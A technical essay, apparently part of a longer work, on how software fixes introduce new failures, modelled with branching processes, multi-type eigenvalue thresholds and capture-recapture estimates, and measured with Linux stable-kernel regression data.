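Brooks was drawing on Belady and Lehman, who held that damage to a program's structure builds up unless developers work specifically to prevent it. They used 21 sets of observations on releases of OS/360 and calculated the share of modules that developers had to handle for each release. The curve they fitted rises from 14 percent at the start to about 67 percent by release 21. They also found that faster work went with a larger share of modules handled, which they took to mean that hurried teams were removing the symptoms of faults and leaving the causes.

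A fix that touches more modules presumably has more chances to break something. But the share of modules handled doesn't measure new faults per fix, and it also includes work on new features. Complex code doesn't always need more repair, either. In *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues cite a study of Cobol programs in which complexity, modularity and frequency of modification together explained only 12 percent of the variation in the repair rate. I would check each project for a rising ratio rather than assume one.

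One of Belady and Lehman's equations shows how the rise could happen. If a repair takes *R* hours and developers make *F* errors per hour of work, each repair introduces *RF* new errors. With 10-hour repairs and one error every 25 hours, *RF* is 0.4, so 40 percent of the team's time goes into repairs and the rest is free for new features. At *RF* = 1, repairs take up all the team's time and the program stops growing. If tangled code doubles both the length of a repair and the error rate, *RF* rises from 0.4 to 1.6, which is above that limit.

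They then added errors that increase with the program's size, which gives a maximum size that a given workforce can sustain. Hiring raises the maximum, but if the organisation later cuts staff, the program may exceed its new maximum, and errors then accumulate.

For a numerical example, take two projects that each start with 100 open failures and a ratio of 0.5. In project A every fix raises the ratio by 0.001, and in project B by 0.0015. On average:

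| Fixes made | Ratio in A | Open failures in A | Ratio in B | Open failures in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 55 | 0.65 | 58 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.80 | 30 |
| 300 | finished | 0 | 0.95 | 18 |
| 400 | finished | 0 | 1.10 | 20 |
| 500 | finished | 0 | 1.25 | 38 |
| 700 | finished | 0 | 1.55 | 118 |

Project A finishes after about 276 fixes, but would have finished after 200 if its ratio had stayed at 0.5. Project B's open failures fall to about 17 after 333 fixes, when its ratio reaches one, and then rise again. At the low point, its manager would have had good reason to think the work was nearly done.

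(These are averages. With Poisson offspring the standard deviation at B's low point is about 16 failures, so a sizeable minority of such projects would reach zero by luck.)

In general, let *g* be the starting gap between the ratio and one, and let *c* be the rise per fix. After *F* fixes the average number of open failures is *N* − *gF* + *cF*²/2, which reaches zero only if

*N* ≤ *g*²/(2*c*)

With 100 failures and a gap of 0.5, the project can finish only if the ratio rises by no more than 0.00125 per fix. Because the gap is squared, a project whose ratio starts at 0.75 instead of 0.5 can clear only a quarter as many failures, at the same rise per fix, before the ratio reaches 1.

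Restructuring can rescue project B if it comes early enough. Suppose the team stops after 200 fixes, with 30 failures open, and cleans up the code so that the ratio goes back to 0.5. The team then needs only about 67 more fixes, even if the ratio starts climbing again at the old rate. This assumes that the restructuring introduces no new failures, which is optimistic.

### A program made of finite parts

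Another, simpler reason the ratio can rise is that there is less left to fix and more to break. *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, by Challet and Le Du, includes this effect in the model of users and programmers mentioned in the opening section.

A program in their model has *L* parts, each made of *M* subparts that are either working or buggy. At each step, each user tries one part at random and reports it with probability proportional to the fraction of its subparts that are buggy. Programmers look for bugs in the same way. A report names only the part, so a programmer who picks up the report reviews all *M* subparts, fixing each buggy one with probability φ and breaking each working one with probability β. A maintainer then compares the old and new versions, with some chance of misjudging each subpart, and accepts the change if the new version seems to have fewer bugs.

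Leave the maintainer out for a moment. If a part has *b* bugs, a rework leaves *b*(1 − φ) of them unfixed on average and adds β(*M* − *b*) new ones. The number of bugs stays level on average when φ*b* = β(*M* − *b*), which gives a resting level of

*b** = β*M*/(φ + β)

The paper gives the resting level as βM/(1 + β − φ) because its later equations use φ for the chance that a bug survives, which contradicts its definition of φ. Under that definition, with φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the resting level is a tenth of the subparts, or two bugs in a part of 20.

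Below the resting level, a rework introduces more bugs than it fixes on average. If one subpart in 20 is buggy, the programmer fixes 0.9 bugs and introduces 1.9, a ratio of about 2.1. If all 20 are buggy, the programmer fixes 18 and can't introduce any. A branching process with a fixed ratio of 2.1 would predict that the last bug has a good chance of setting off endless growth in the number of bugs.

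Yet the program can still reach zero bugs. A rework occasionally happens to leave every subpart working, and once that happens nobody reports the part again, so nobody touches it. With φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, each subpart has a 90 percent chance of working after a rework, whatever state it was in before. The whole part is therefore clean with probability 0.9^*M*:

| Subparts per part, *M* | Chance that a rework leaves the part clean | Average reworks needed |
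|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 8 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 68 |
| 100 | 0.003% | nearly 38,000 |

In principle, a finite program always becomes free of bugs eventually, but with large parts this may take longer than anyone will wait. Dividing 100 subparts into five separate parts of 20 cuts the expected number of reworks from nearly 38,000 to about 41. More careful programmers have a similar effect because they lower β. At β = 0.05, a part with 40 subparts and one remaining bug has about a 12 percent chance of being free of bugs after one rework, the same as a part with 20 subparts at β = 0.1.

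Smaller parts aren't always better, though. For a program of fixed total size, Challet and Le Du's simulations always had a best value of *M*, presumably because a programmer reworks only one part per step, so very small parts require many steps.

The maintainer's skill matters less than the programmers' skill. Even a perfect maintainer doesn't change the 12 percent chance that a rework of a 20-subpart part produces a clean version. Rejecting bad versions keeps the part from getting worse, but the average wait is still eight attempts. A maintainer who accepts changes at random roughly doubles that wait. In the simulations, better programmers shortened the time to a bug-free program much more than a better maintainer did. Adding users or programmers helped at first, with diminishing returns.

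False bug reports do more damage. If users report a part that has no bugs and a programmer reworks it without checking, a part with 20 subparts has an 88 percent chance of ending up with at least one bug. A system that reaches zero bugs then no longer stays there.

Challet and Le Du also simulated the history of Linux. They took the number of programmers from the project's credits file, used published estimates of the number of users, and let the code grow as the real code had. They assumed that new parts start out completely buggy and that the maintainer accepts changes at random. With φ = 0.8 and β = 0.05, the number of bugs per part fell and stayed low as the program grew, but with β = 0.15 it had large upward swings. By the reasoning above, and before allowing for the maintainer, a typical part needs three or four reworks to be free of bugs in the first case and about 30 in the second.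 Because a growing program keeps supplying new parts, the second case probably requires more reworks than the programmers can handle.

They inferred from the model that, because Linux is known to be stable, its programmers must be better than some minimum. They didn't measure φ or β. Counts of Linux regressions, which come later, are better evidence about the ratio.

The model's weakest assumption is that a change to one part never affects another. Challet and Lombardoni, in *Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures*, mapped the dependencies between 1,460 packages in a Linux distribution and between the functions of four large open-source programs. Most components had few dependents, but a few had a great many. A fault in a widely used component can make dozens of others misbehave, which still counts as one failure if one fix cures it. But updating a shared library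 can break programs that relied on its old behaviour, and each may need its own fix. When dependencies are this uneven, splitting the code into smaller parts will help less than 0.9^*M* suggests, and a few fixes may cause most of the new failures.

### Which model to use

The choice of model depends on what causes new failures. For each fix, a team should record how many new failures it introduced, whether they were in the same part of the program, and how many fixes came before it.

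| What the records show | Model to use | What decides whether the loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| New failures per fix stay about level | Ohba and Chou for dates, a branching process for odds | Whether the ratio is below one |
| New failures per fix rise with the number of fixes | The rising-ratio calculation | Whether *N* is below *g*²/(2*c*) |
| Failures keep arriving when nobody is fixing anything | Constant arrivals, as in the straight-line Yamada model, added to the ratio | Whether the team's capacity exceeds the load |
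| Most new failures are in the part under repair, and clean parts are left alone | Challet and Le Du | The size of the parts and the chance of breaking a working subpart |

The cases in the first two rows are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose the project with 100 failures and a starting ratio of 0.5 has a ratio that rises by 0.00125 per fix, the largest rise that still lets it finish. The ratio averages 0.56 over the first 100 fixes and 0.69 over the next 100. With Poisson offspring, the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so the rise would be hard to distinguish from chance even after 200 fixes, when the project would have finished at a constant ratio. A team with a short record should therefore plan with the constant-ratio model, but also calculate the smallest rise that would keep the project from finishing. If the team can't rule out a rise that large from its records,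 it shouldn't promise a finishing date.

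## Weighting failures by severity and by the chance of finding them

So far a single ratio has covered all the failures in a project, apart from the split between primary and secondary faults. But failures may range from a misspelled error message to destroyed data, and some turn up in the first test while others go unnoticed for years. A branching process can account for these differences by sorting failures into types, each with its own offspring. Morand (2026), in *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, credits the first two-type version to Bartlett in 1946 and the general version to Kolmogorov and Dmitriev a year later.

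### A table instead of a single ratio

Let *K*(*i*, *j*) be the mean number of type-*j* failures that fixing one type-*i* failure introduces. Suppose a team sorts its failures into minor and severe ones, finds all of them, and records these means:

| | New minor failures | New severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a minor failure | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Fixing a severe failure | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Fixing a severe failure introduces 2.1 new failures on average, perhaps because it means rewriting a lot of code. With only one type, a ratio of 2.1 would be far above the threshold. But here the loop dies out quickly, even if half of the first 100 failures are severe:

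| Round | Minor | Severe | Total | Total ÷ previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 6 | 116 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 34 | 2.8 | 36.8 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.36 |

The backlog grows at first because of the severe failures in round 0. But nearly all the failures in round 1 are minor, and fixing minor failures introduces very few new ones. A manager who pooled all the fixes after one round would measure 1.16 new failures per fix, and might scrap a project that needs only about 274 fixes in total.

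By round 3 the mix has settled at about 93 percent minor and 7 percent severe, and each later round is about 0.36 times the size of the one before. That multiple is the *largest eigenvalue* of the table. When there are several types of failure, it replaces the effective ratio, so the convergence threshold is a largest eigenvalue of one.

For two types, let *T* = *K*(1,1) + *K*(2,2) and *D* = *K*(1,1)*K*(2,2) − *K*(1,2)*K*(2,1). The largest eigenvalue is then

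½(*T* + √(*T*² − 4*D*))

In the example *T* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, which gives 0.356.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to tell whether a disease can spread among people who differ in age or behaviour. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, defined the number of new cases that a "typical" infected person causes as this eigenvalue. The table is known as the *next-generation matrix*, and Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, explain how to build one. (They put the parent in the column instead of the row, which doesn't affect the eigenvalue.)

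The 1990 paper also explains why one can't calculate growth from only the type with the most offspring. Its example is a disease that passes from people to an insect and back. If it spreads very efficiently in one direction but not in the other, generations of fast and slow spread alternate. The average growth per generation is therefore the square root of the product of two numbers, the average number of new infections each case causes in each direction.

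The same could happen in software. Suppose fixing a security failure introduces 4 slowdowns on average, because the new checks take time, and fixing a slowdown introduces 0.1 security failures on average, because programmers remove checks. Starting from 100 security failures, the team gets 400 slowdowns, then 40 security failures, then 160 slowdowns, then 16 security failures. The eigenvalue is √(4 × 0.1), or about 0.63. If fixing a slowdown introduced 0.3 security failures instead, the product would be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the loop could go on forever.

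This suggests a quick test, which *Multipartite random graphs with given degrees* (2026) gives in general form. The test is to find a cycle of failure types, each of which leads to the next, and multiply the means along it. If the product is above one and the project's initial failures can lead to that cycle, the loop has some chance of never ending. Finding no such cycle doesn't prove convergence. For example, if fixing either of two types introduces an average of 0.6 failures of each, no cycle has a product above 0.6, but each fix introduces an average of 1.2 failures and the eigenvalue is 1.2.

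The version of the threshold rule that Morand quotes requires that, after some fixed number of rounds, a failure of any type can have descendants of every type. Like the single-type rule, it also excludes the case in which every fix introduces exactly one failure. The slowdown example doesn't meet the first condition because its types alternate. But in *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multi-type Galton-Watson process*, Okada and Nishiura (2026) prove the rule for any table in which each type can eventually lead to every other.

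Primary and secondary faults don't meet even that condition, since fixing a secondary fault never introduces a primary one. The largest eigenvalue of their table is α₂, which agrees with the earlier result that whether the loop ends depends only on α₂. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) gives a similar table for a disease. Each infection of one type causes 1.2 new infections on average, but 0.4 of those are of another type that can't cause the first, and the largest eigenvalue is only 0.8.

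### Severity changes the harm but not the threshold

If each minor failure has a severity weight of 1 and each of the rare severe failures has a weight of 10, the threshold stays the same. This is because a severe failure counts ten times as much both when a fix introduces it and when a later fix removes it.

Weighting replaces each table entry *K*(*i*, *j*) with *K*(*i*, *j*)*w*ⱼ/*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of type *i*. The 0.02 and the 2.0 both become 0.2, and the other two entries stay the same. *T* and *D* don't change, so the eigenvalue is still 0.356. Weighting leaves the eigenvalue unchanged for any number of types and any positive weights.

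The weights do change the expected harm. Suppose each failure causes harm in proportion to its weight before the team fixes it. If a project starts with 100 minor failures, the team will fix about 135 failures in all, 132 minor and 3 severe, whatever the weights. With a weight of 10 for severe failures, the total harm is about 162 units, mostly from minor failures. With a weight of 100, it is about 426 units, more than two thirds of it from severe failures.

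At a weight of 100, harm can also rise while the number of failures falls. The first round turns 100 minor failures into 20 minor and 2 severe ones, which cuts the number of failures from 100 to 22 but raises harm from 100 units to 220. If the team runs out of money at that point, its fixes will have increased the total harm.

Weights are also useful for proving that a loop converges. For each type, add up the weights of the failures that a fix introduces and divide by the weight of the failure it removes. Call the result the type's *weighted ratio*. With weights of 1 and 10:

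- minor: (0.2 × 1 + 0.02 × 10) / 1 = 0.4
- severe: (2.0 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) / 10 = 0.3

The largest eigenvalue always lies between the smallest and the largest weighted ratio, so here it is between 0.3 and 0.4. The upper bound holds because, if no type has a weighted ratio above 0.4, the total weight of each round is on average at most 0.4 times that of the round before, whatever the mix of types. *Bounding the row sum arithmetic mean by Perron roots of row-permuted matrices* (2022) and *A matrix realization of spectral bounds of the spectral radius* (2017) both state the general bound.

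If every type's weighted ratio is below one, the loop converges. The weights can be any positive numbers, whether or not they measure harm. In the example, every weight for severe failures between about 2.3 and 40 puts both ratios below one. Equal weights give ratios of 0.22 and 2.1, which don't show whether the loop converges. If a loop converges, suitable weights always exist. One choice is to weight each type by the average number of fixes that one failure of that type leads to, including its own. In the example, that is 1.35 for a minor failure and 4.12 for a severe one.

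The test also needs less data than the eigenvalue. With ten types of failure, the full table has 100 entries, and many would be estimated from only one or two fixes. The test needs only ten weighted ratios, and a team could check whether each is safely below one without estimating it precisely. Rare types are still a problem, because a team that has fixed four severe failures knows very little about what fixing the next one will do.

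### Failures that the search misses

The example above assumed that the team finds every failure. Missed failures lead to no fixes, so if the team misses some, each *K*(*i*, *j*) becomes *d*ⱼ*K*(*i*, *j*), where *d*ⱼ is the probability of detecting a failure of type *j*. The largest eigenvalue of the new table determines whether the loop ends.

Suppose each fix introduces, on average, 0.3 visible failures, which the team's search always finds, and 0.9 hidden ones, which it finds with probability 0.1. The introduction ratio is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, but the effective ratio is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39. Starting from 100 visible failures, the loop ends after about 100/(1 − 0.39) = 164 fixes. Those fixes introduce about 148 hidden failures, of which the team finds about 15 and leaves about 133 in the program.

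The introduction ratio provides another way to check the total. Each fix removes one failure and introduces 1.2, a net increase of 0.2, so 164 fixes turn 100 failures into about 133. On average, patching reduces the number of failures only if the introduction ratio is below one.

From the team's side, this looks like a success. The searches find 100 failures, then 39, 15, 6, 2 and 1. A project whose fixes introduced 0.39 visible failures each and no hidden ones would have exactly the same record and would end with a clean program. So a search that has gone quiet doesn't show that a system is clean, and no analysis of the number of failures found per round can tell these two projects apart. (Some fixes may even turn visible failures into hidden ones, a possibility that a later section examines for AI training.)

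The phrase "with probability 0.1" has to mean the chance that the team's method *ever* finds a given hidden failure. This is often realistic, because running the same tests again mostly finds the same failures. But if each hidden failure had another 10 percent chance of being found in every round, the team would eventually find them all, and the effective ratio would be 1.2. A later section covers the intermediate case, where detection improves as the team searches harder.

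The team learns much more from a new search that is independent of the old one. If the new search also has a 10 percent chance of finding each hidden failure, it should find about 13 of the 133. If it finds none, the number of hidden failures is probably much smaller than 133, but it needn't be zero. How reassuring it is to find nothing depends almost entirely on the search's detection probability. At 10 percent, a search would miss all of 28 hidden failures about 5 percent of the time. At 50 percent, it would miss all of four hidden failures about 6 percent of the time.

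### The expected harm that remains

The calculation for the hidden stock works for any number of types. Let *N*ⱼ be the number of type-*j* failures known at the start, and *F*ⱼ the average number that the team fixes in total. The team fixes the known ones and those it later finds, so

*F*ⱼ = *N*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ Σᵢ *F*ᵢ*K*(*i*, *j*)

This gives one equation for each type, and solving them together gives the *F*s, provided the loop converges. Let *h*ⱼ be the number of type-*j* failures that were there from the start and that the search never finds. The expected remaining harm is then

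Σⱼ *w*ⱼ [*h*ⱼ + (1 − *d*ⱼ) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ*K*(*i*, *j*)]

The bracket is the number of type *j* failures that the search missed, both those present at the start and those that fixes introduced. In the example, *h* is zero, so the bracket for hidden failures is 0.9 × 0.9 × 164, or 133. If the program also had 200 older failures that the search would never find, 333 would remain.

The team's patching removed 100 visible failures and left 133 hidden ones, so it reduced the total harm only if a hidden failure does less than about 75 percent as much harm as a visible one.

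That may well be true if the tests resemble ordinary use, since a failure that they rarely trigger will then also rarely trouble users. But the argument doesn't work for security holes, because an attacker will look in places that ordinary use never reaches. Nor does it work for a system used under conditions nobody tested. The severity weight should therefore reflect how often a failure will happen in actual use, as well as how bad each occurrence is. A team that sets weights from its own test results will tend to give low weights to the failures its tests miss.

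### Estimating detection by planting failures

The formula requires detection probabilities, which ordinary bug records don't contain. One way to get them is to plant known failures in the system and see how many the searchers find. Programmers in the 1970s called this *bebugging* or *error seeding*. The computer scientist Gerald Weinberg had described it as a way to train and motivate programmers and cure their overconfidence. He had borrowed it from an air defence system that did something similar to keep radar operators alert. Using it to estimate how many faults remain came later.

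Suppose someone plants 20 failures, and a team that doesn't know where they are finds 12 of them along with 30 real ones. The estimated detection probability is 12/20, or 60 percent. If the search is equally good at finding real failures, there were about 30/0.6 = 50 of them, and about 20 haven't been found.

With only 20 planted failures, this estimate is rough. The standard error of the 60 percent is about 11 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way puts the detection probability between 38 and 82 percent and the number of real failures left between 7 and 49.

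The bigger worry is that planted failures may be easier to find than real ones. People can only plant failures they have thought of, and they will often have thought of tests for those. In the example with visible and hidden failures, a team that planted only visible ones would find all of them and conclude that no failures were left. Planting each type separately helps, but only for types that someone knows about. The planted failures also mustn't interfere with the real ones, for example by crashing the program before a tester can reach a real failure. Afterwards, someone has to remove all the planted failures without breaking anything.

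### Comparing two independent searches

The other method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then count the marked animals in the next catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) says the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992.

Two teams search the same version of a program without consulting each other. The first finds *n*₁ failures, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* failures are on both lists. The second team found *m* of the *n*₁ failures that the first had shown to exist, so its detection probability is about *m*/*n*₁. If it did equally well on all the other failures, the total number is about

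*n*₁*n*₂/*m*

For example, if the teams find 30 and 24 failures and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 42 different failures, so about 18 are left. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that the total is probably high if many defects were found by only one inspector, and low if the inspectors mostly found the same ones.

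The method needs no planted failures, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that three counts are enough: those found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. But it makes several assumptions:

- The two searches are independent. If both teams use the same tools, they will find the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. If they agree to search different parts of the program, the lists will hardly overlap and it will be too high.
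- Nobody changes the program between the searches. Fixing a failure makes it impossible for the second team to find it, and may introduce others, so both teams have to finish before the fixing starts.
- Someone can tell when two reports describe the same failure. Missed duplicates make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.
- A given search is equally likely to find any of the failures.

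The last assumption is the most troublesome, as the earlier example shows. After 100 fixes, the program has 30 new visible failures and 90 new hidden ones. Two independent teams each find all 30 visible failures and about 9 hidden ones, so each list has 39. The lists share the 30 visible failures and, on average, 0.9 hidden ones. The formula gives 39 × 39/30.9, or about 49 failures, but there are 120. The teams have found 47 different failures between them, so they would conclude that about 2 are left, when there are still 73.

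They would also estimate the introduction ratio at 0.49, when the correct value is 1.2. The large overlap on easy failures makes both searches look good, but it gives almost no evidence of how well they find hard ones.

Studies of real inspections also found underestimates. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, and they proposed a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial.

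More searchers make better models possible. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the models into four kinds, according to whether bugs are equally easy to find and whether testers are equally good at finding them. Briand, el Emam and colleagues recommend using the *jackknife* estimator with a model that lets some defects be easier to find than others. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most of the evaluations they reviewed recommended the same combination, though the field lacked experience applying it.

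The simplest jackknife estimate is the number of different failures found plus (*t* − 1)/*t* times the number found by only one searcher, where *t* is the number of searchers. In the example, four independent teams would find about 61 different failures, 26 of them found by only one team. The estimate is 61 + ¾ × 26, or about 81. This is much better than 49 but still well short of 120. It would put the introduction ratio at 0.81, below one, when the true ratio is 1.2.

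Estimating each type separately removes the bias if the types are right. For the hidden failures alone, two lists of 9 with an average overlap of 0.9 give the correct total of 90. But the actual overlap must be a whole number, and with an average of 0.9 it will be zero about 40 percent of the time, which makes the formula divide by zero.

*Crowdtesting* (2018), which applies the method to bug reports from large groups of outside testers, uses *n*₁ + *n*₂ as the total when two searches have no overlap. That sum is the number of bugs already found, so it implies that none are left. But two searches that find completely different failures are a strong sign that many more remain, and the team should keep searching before it estimates anything.

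## Measuring the ratio in software projects

The effective ratio is easier to measure than a ratio that includes missed failures, because it counts only the new failures that people find. Estimating how many were missed requires planted failures or a second search. Good version-control records usually include most of the failures that were found. The hard part is tracing each one to the fix that caused it.

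### Counting the offspring of a set of fixes

1. Choose the fixes by date, for example every fix merged between January and March. Starting from fixes that people remember as bad would make the ratio too high.
2. For each later failure, find the change that introduced it. If that change is one of the chosen fixes, the failure is its offspring.
3. Follow every fix for the same length of time, such as a year. Otherwise old fixes will look worse than recent ones simply because people have had longer to find their side effects.
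4. Count new failures, not bad fixes, and include failures that people have found but not yet repaired.
5. Report a low figure that uses only the links someone has established, and a high figure that allows for missing links.

Suppose a team makes 200 fixes and, within a year of each, traces 14 new failures to 10 of them. The bad-fix rate is 5 percent, but the ratio of new failures to fixes is 14/200, or 0.07. If the team could trace only 70 percent of the failures it found that year, and fixes caused the same share of the other 30 percent, the ratio is 0.10. The team should report a range of 0.07 to 0.10 and add that the sample is small. If the number of new failures per fix follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the 0.07 estimate is about 0.02.

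A revert undoes a fix, which removes the side effect but brings back the original failure. It can therefore count as two offspring, the side effect and the old failure that someone now has to fix again.

For step 2, the best evidence is a note by the developer who diagnosed the failure. Without one, a common substitute is the *SZZ* method, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, which finds the earlier change that last touched the lines a fix changed. The method can't trace a fix that only adds lines, since there are no old lines to look up. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, used it to fill gaps in their records, but only for single-file fixes, because a fix that touches several files may trace back to several earlier changes.

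### The Linux stable kernels

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has unusually good public records. Its developers store each change as a *commit*, and a developer who fixes a bug is expected to add a *Fixes tag*, a line naming the commit that introduced the bug. After a main release such as 4.19, maintainers copy later fixes into a *stable series* of updates, so 4.19.102 is the 102nd update to 4.19. Because a stable series should contain almost nothing but fixes, a commit whose Fixes tag names another commit in the same series probably corrects a bug that an earlier fix introduced.

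Corbet (2020) counted these links in *Revisiting stable-kernel regressions*, an article for the news site LWN. The 4.19.102 series had 11,758 commits, of which 588 repaired an earlier commit in the series. In 176 of these, the bad commit and its repair came out in the same update, so no stable release contained the bug. Corbet subtracted them, which left 412 visible *regressions*, where an update broke something that used to work.

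Dividing 412 by all 11,758 commits gives 3.5 percent. That figure is correct only if none of the commits without a Fixes tag repaired an earlier fix, and only 5,647 commits had one. If the untagged commits repaired earlier fixes as often as the tagged ones, the rate is 412/5,647, or 7.3 percent. For 4.4.213, the corresponding rates are 602/14,210, or 4.2 percent, and 602/5,110, or 11.8 percent. That range is wider because only 36 percent of its commits had tags, compared with 48 percent. The higher figures are probably overestimates, since a developer who repairs recent damage is more likely than most to know which commit to name in the tag.

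Corbet was interested in what users experience, so it made sense to leave out the same-release repairs. For the amount of work in a patching loop they should go back in, because somebody still had to find each of those bugs and fix it:

| Series | Commits | Later repairs | Visible regressions | Rate for users | Rate for the patching loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4.213 | 14,210 | 834 | 602 | 4.2–11.8% | 5.9–16.3% |
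| 4.9.213 | 15,647 | 951 | 722 | 4.6–11.5% | 6.1–15.1% |
| 4.14.170 | 15,527 | 985 | 732 | 4.7–10.9% | 6.3–14.6% |
| 4.19.102 | 11,758 | 588 | 412 | 3.5–7.3% | 5.0–10.4% |
| 5.4.18 | 2,423 | 74 | 45 | 1.9–3.0% | 3.1–5.0% |

The numerator is the number of later repairs, so a commit that needed three repairs counts three times. These percentages therefore estimate the effective ratio (0.05 to 0.10 for 4.19.102), not the share of bad fixes.

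### How the count grows with time

The newest series in the table has the lowest rate, but people had also had less time to find its regressions, so the low rate does not necessarily mean that the maintainers were getting better at choosing fixes. LWN had run the same analysis in 2016, when the 4.4 series had reached 4.4.14 and had 1,712 commits. Of those, 39 repaired earlier commits, a rate of 2.3 percent. By 4.4.213, Corbet found 110 repairs of regressions that had entered the series in 4.4.14 or earlier, which raised the rate for the same 1,712 commits to 6.4 percent.

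This is the best estimate in the LWN data, because it follows one set of fixes for more than three years. Scaling it up for missing tags, as Corbet did for the whole series, gives about 0.18, so the ratio for those early fixes was between 0.06 and about 0.18. A team measuring it in 2016 would have reported 0.02.

It also weakens Corbet's suggestion that the growing volume of patches had raised the rate of regressions as well as their number. Corbet based this on the rates being lower in 2016 than in 2020. But the early commits, followed to 2020, have a rate of 6.4 percent, slightly above the 5.9 percent for the whole 4.4 series. The rate may still have risen, since the later commits had less time for regressions to be found, but the difference between the 2016 and 2020 figures is not evidence that it did.

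If the bugs that fixes introduce stay hidden as long as Linux kernel bugs in general, following each fix for about eight months would catch half of the offspring. Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, analysed 125,000 kernel bugs and found that they stay hidden for 2.1 years on average. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years and reports that people find 86.5 percent of the bugs within five years. A team could roughly double its eight-month count to allow for the offspring found later. This correction leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and it may be too large for side effects of fixes, which Xiao and colleagues say people often notice quickly.

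### Whether the kernel gains or loses bugs overall

A related question is whether developers fix more bugs than they introduce. For each main kernel release, Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, compared the number of older bugs it fixed with the number of its own bugs that later releases had to fix. According to LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, release 4.9 fixed 785 older bugs and introduced 1,278. Fixes overtook new bugs at release 5.1, which fixed 1,420 and introduced 1,223. Release 6.0, then about two months old, had fixed 2,112 and apparently introduced only 242.

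The last figure is clearly an effect of late discovery, and Corbet expected the crossing point to move. *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025) repeated the analysis 16 releases later and found that it had moved to 5.8. In the 2022 data, 5.8 had 1,771 bugs fixed and 1,308 introduced. For those counts to become equal, developers must have found about 460 more bugs introduced in that release in under three years. But the crossing point moved more slowly than new releases came out, so a release may one day permanently show more bugs fixed than introduced.

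Tagging habits also distort this comparison. The count of bugs fixed in an old release depends on how carefully developers tagged their fixes at the time, while the count of bugs introduced in it comes from later fixes, made when tagging was more common. This makes old releases look worse than they were, so some of the apparent improvement before 5.8 is probably better record-keeping.

Even with perfect tags, these counts wouldn't give the effective ratio, because they include bugs that came with new features. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (Ruohonen and Alami, 2024) cites earlier research in which new or changed features caused more than half of the kernel's regressions.

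The LWN table shows how much it matters to count offspring instead of bad commits. For release 4.19, 871 commits needed fixes and had 1,351 bugs between them, or 1.55 each. Many of these commits were large additions such as new drivers, so the figure for ordinary fixes is probably lower. One reader counted about 600 tags for the btrfs file system and found an average of 1.29 fixes per faulty commit.

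More recently, *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined only fixes. It covered 6,946 fixed bugs found by Google's syzbot, which continuously tests the kernel with automatically generated inputs. At least 4.1 percent of the fixes repaired another fix in the collection, and at least 2.1 percent were later repaired. If both figures are based on the same links between fixes, each repaired fix needed about two repairs on average, and the effective ratio is at least 0.041.

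In one example, a fix made the networking code hold on to an object while it was in use. Sockets in a certain state have no such object, so the fix itself had to be corrected. No test covered that rule. Both percentages are lower bounds because they leave out repairs of bugs that syzbot didn't report.

### Missing tags, wrong tags and urgent fixes

Kernel developers have become much more careful about tagging. Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable kernels, replied to Corbet that 7.3 percent of main-kernel commits between releases 4.4 and 4.9 had a Fixes tag, compared with 15 percent between 5.0 and 5.5. If the true ratio had stayed the same, the increase in tagging alone would have made it appear to double.

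Record-keeping habits also differ between groups of developers. Of the 30 commits that had needed the most fixes by 2022, 22 involved networking. A commenter who claims to have invented the tag said that the networking developers began to require it earlier than others. They also never *rebase*, which here means folding a repair into the original commit before release. When developers do rebase, a bad fix and its repair become one commit, and the offspring disappears from the records. A difference between two teams' tags may therefore reflect only a difference in how well they keep records.

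A tag can also name the wrong commit, or one that introduced no bug. One commit in Corbet's list deleted six lines and needed 24 later fixes. According to a reader, those fixes all made the same mechanical change in different places, and developers split them up because different people maintain the files. If a failure is something that needs its own fix, the commit had one offspring or none. Fixes for bugs that predate the current version history are tagged to the commit that opened it in 2005. That commit had 355 fixes in 2022 and 657 in 2025.

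Some histories are too tangled for any counting rule, including one that Corbet didn't try to count. In that case, a commit entered the stable series in 4.19.2, and the maintainers reverted it in 4.19.3 because it caused regressions and, according to the complaint, fixed nothing. They restored it on request in 4.19.6. Two more commits followed in 4.19.35, one to repair a related problem and one that was supposedly the original commit again.

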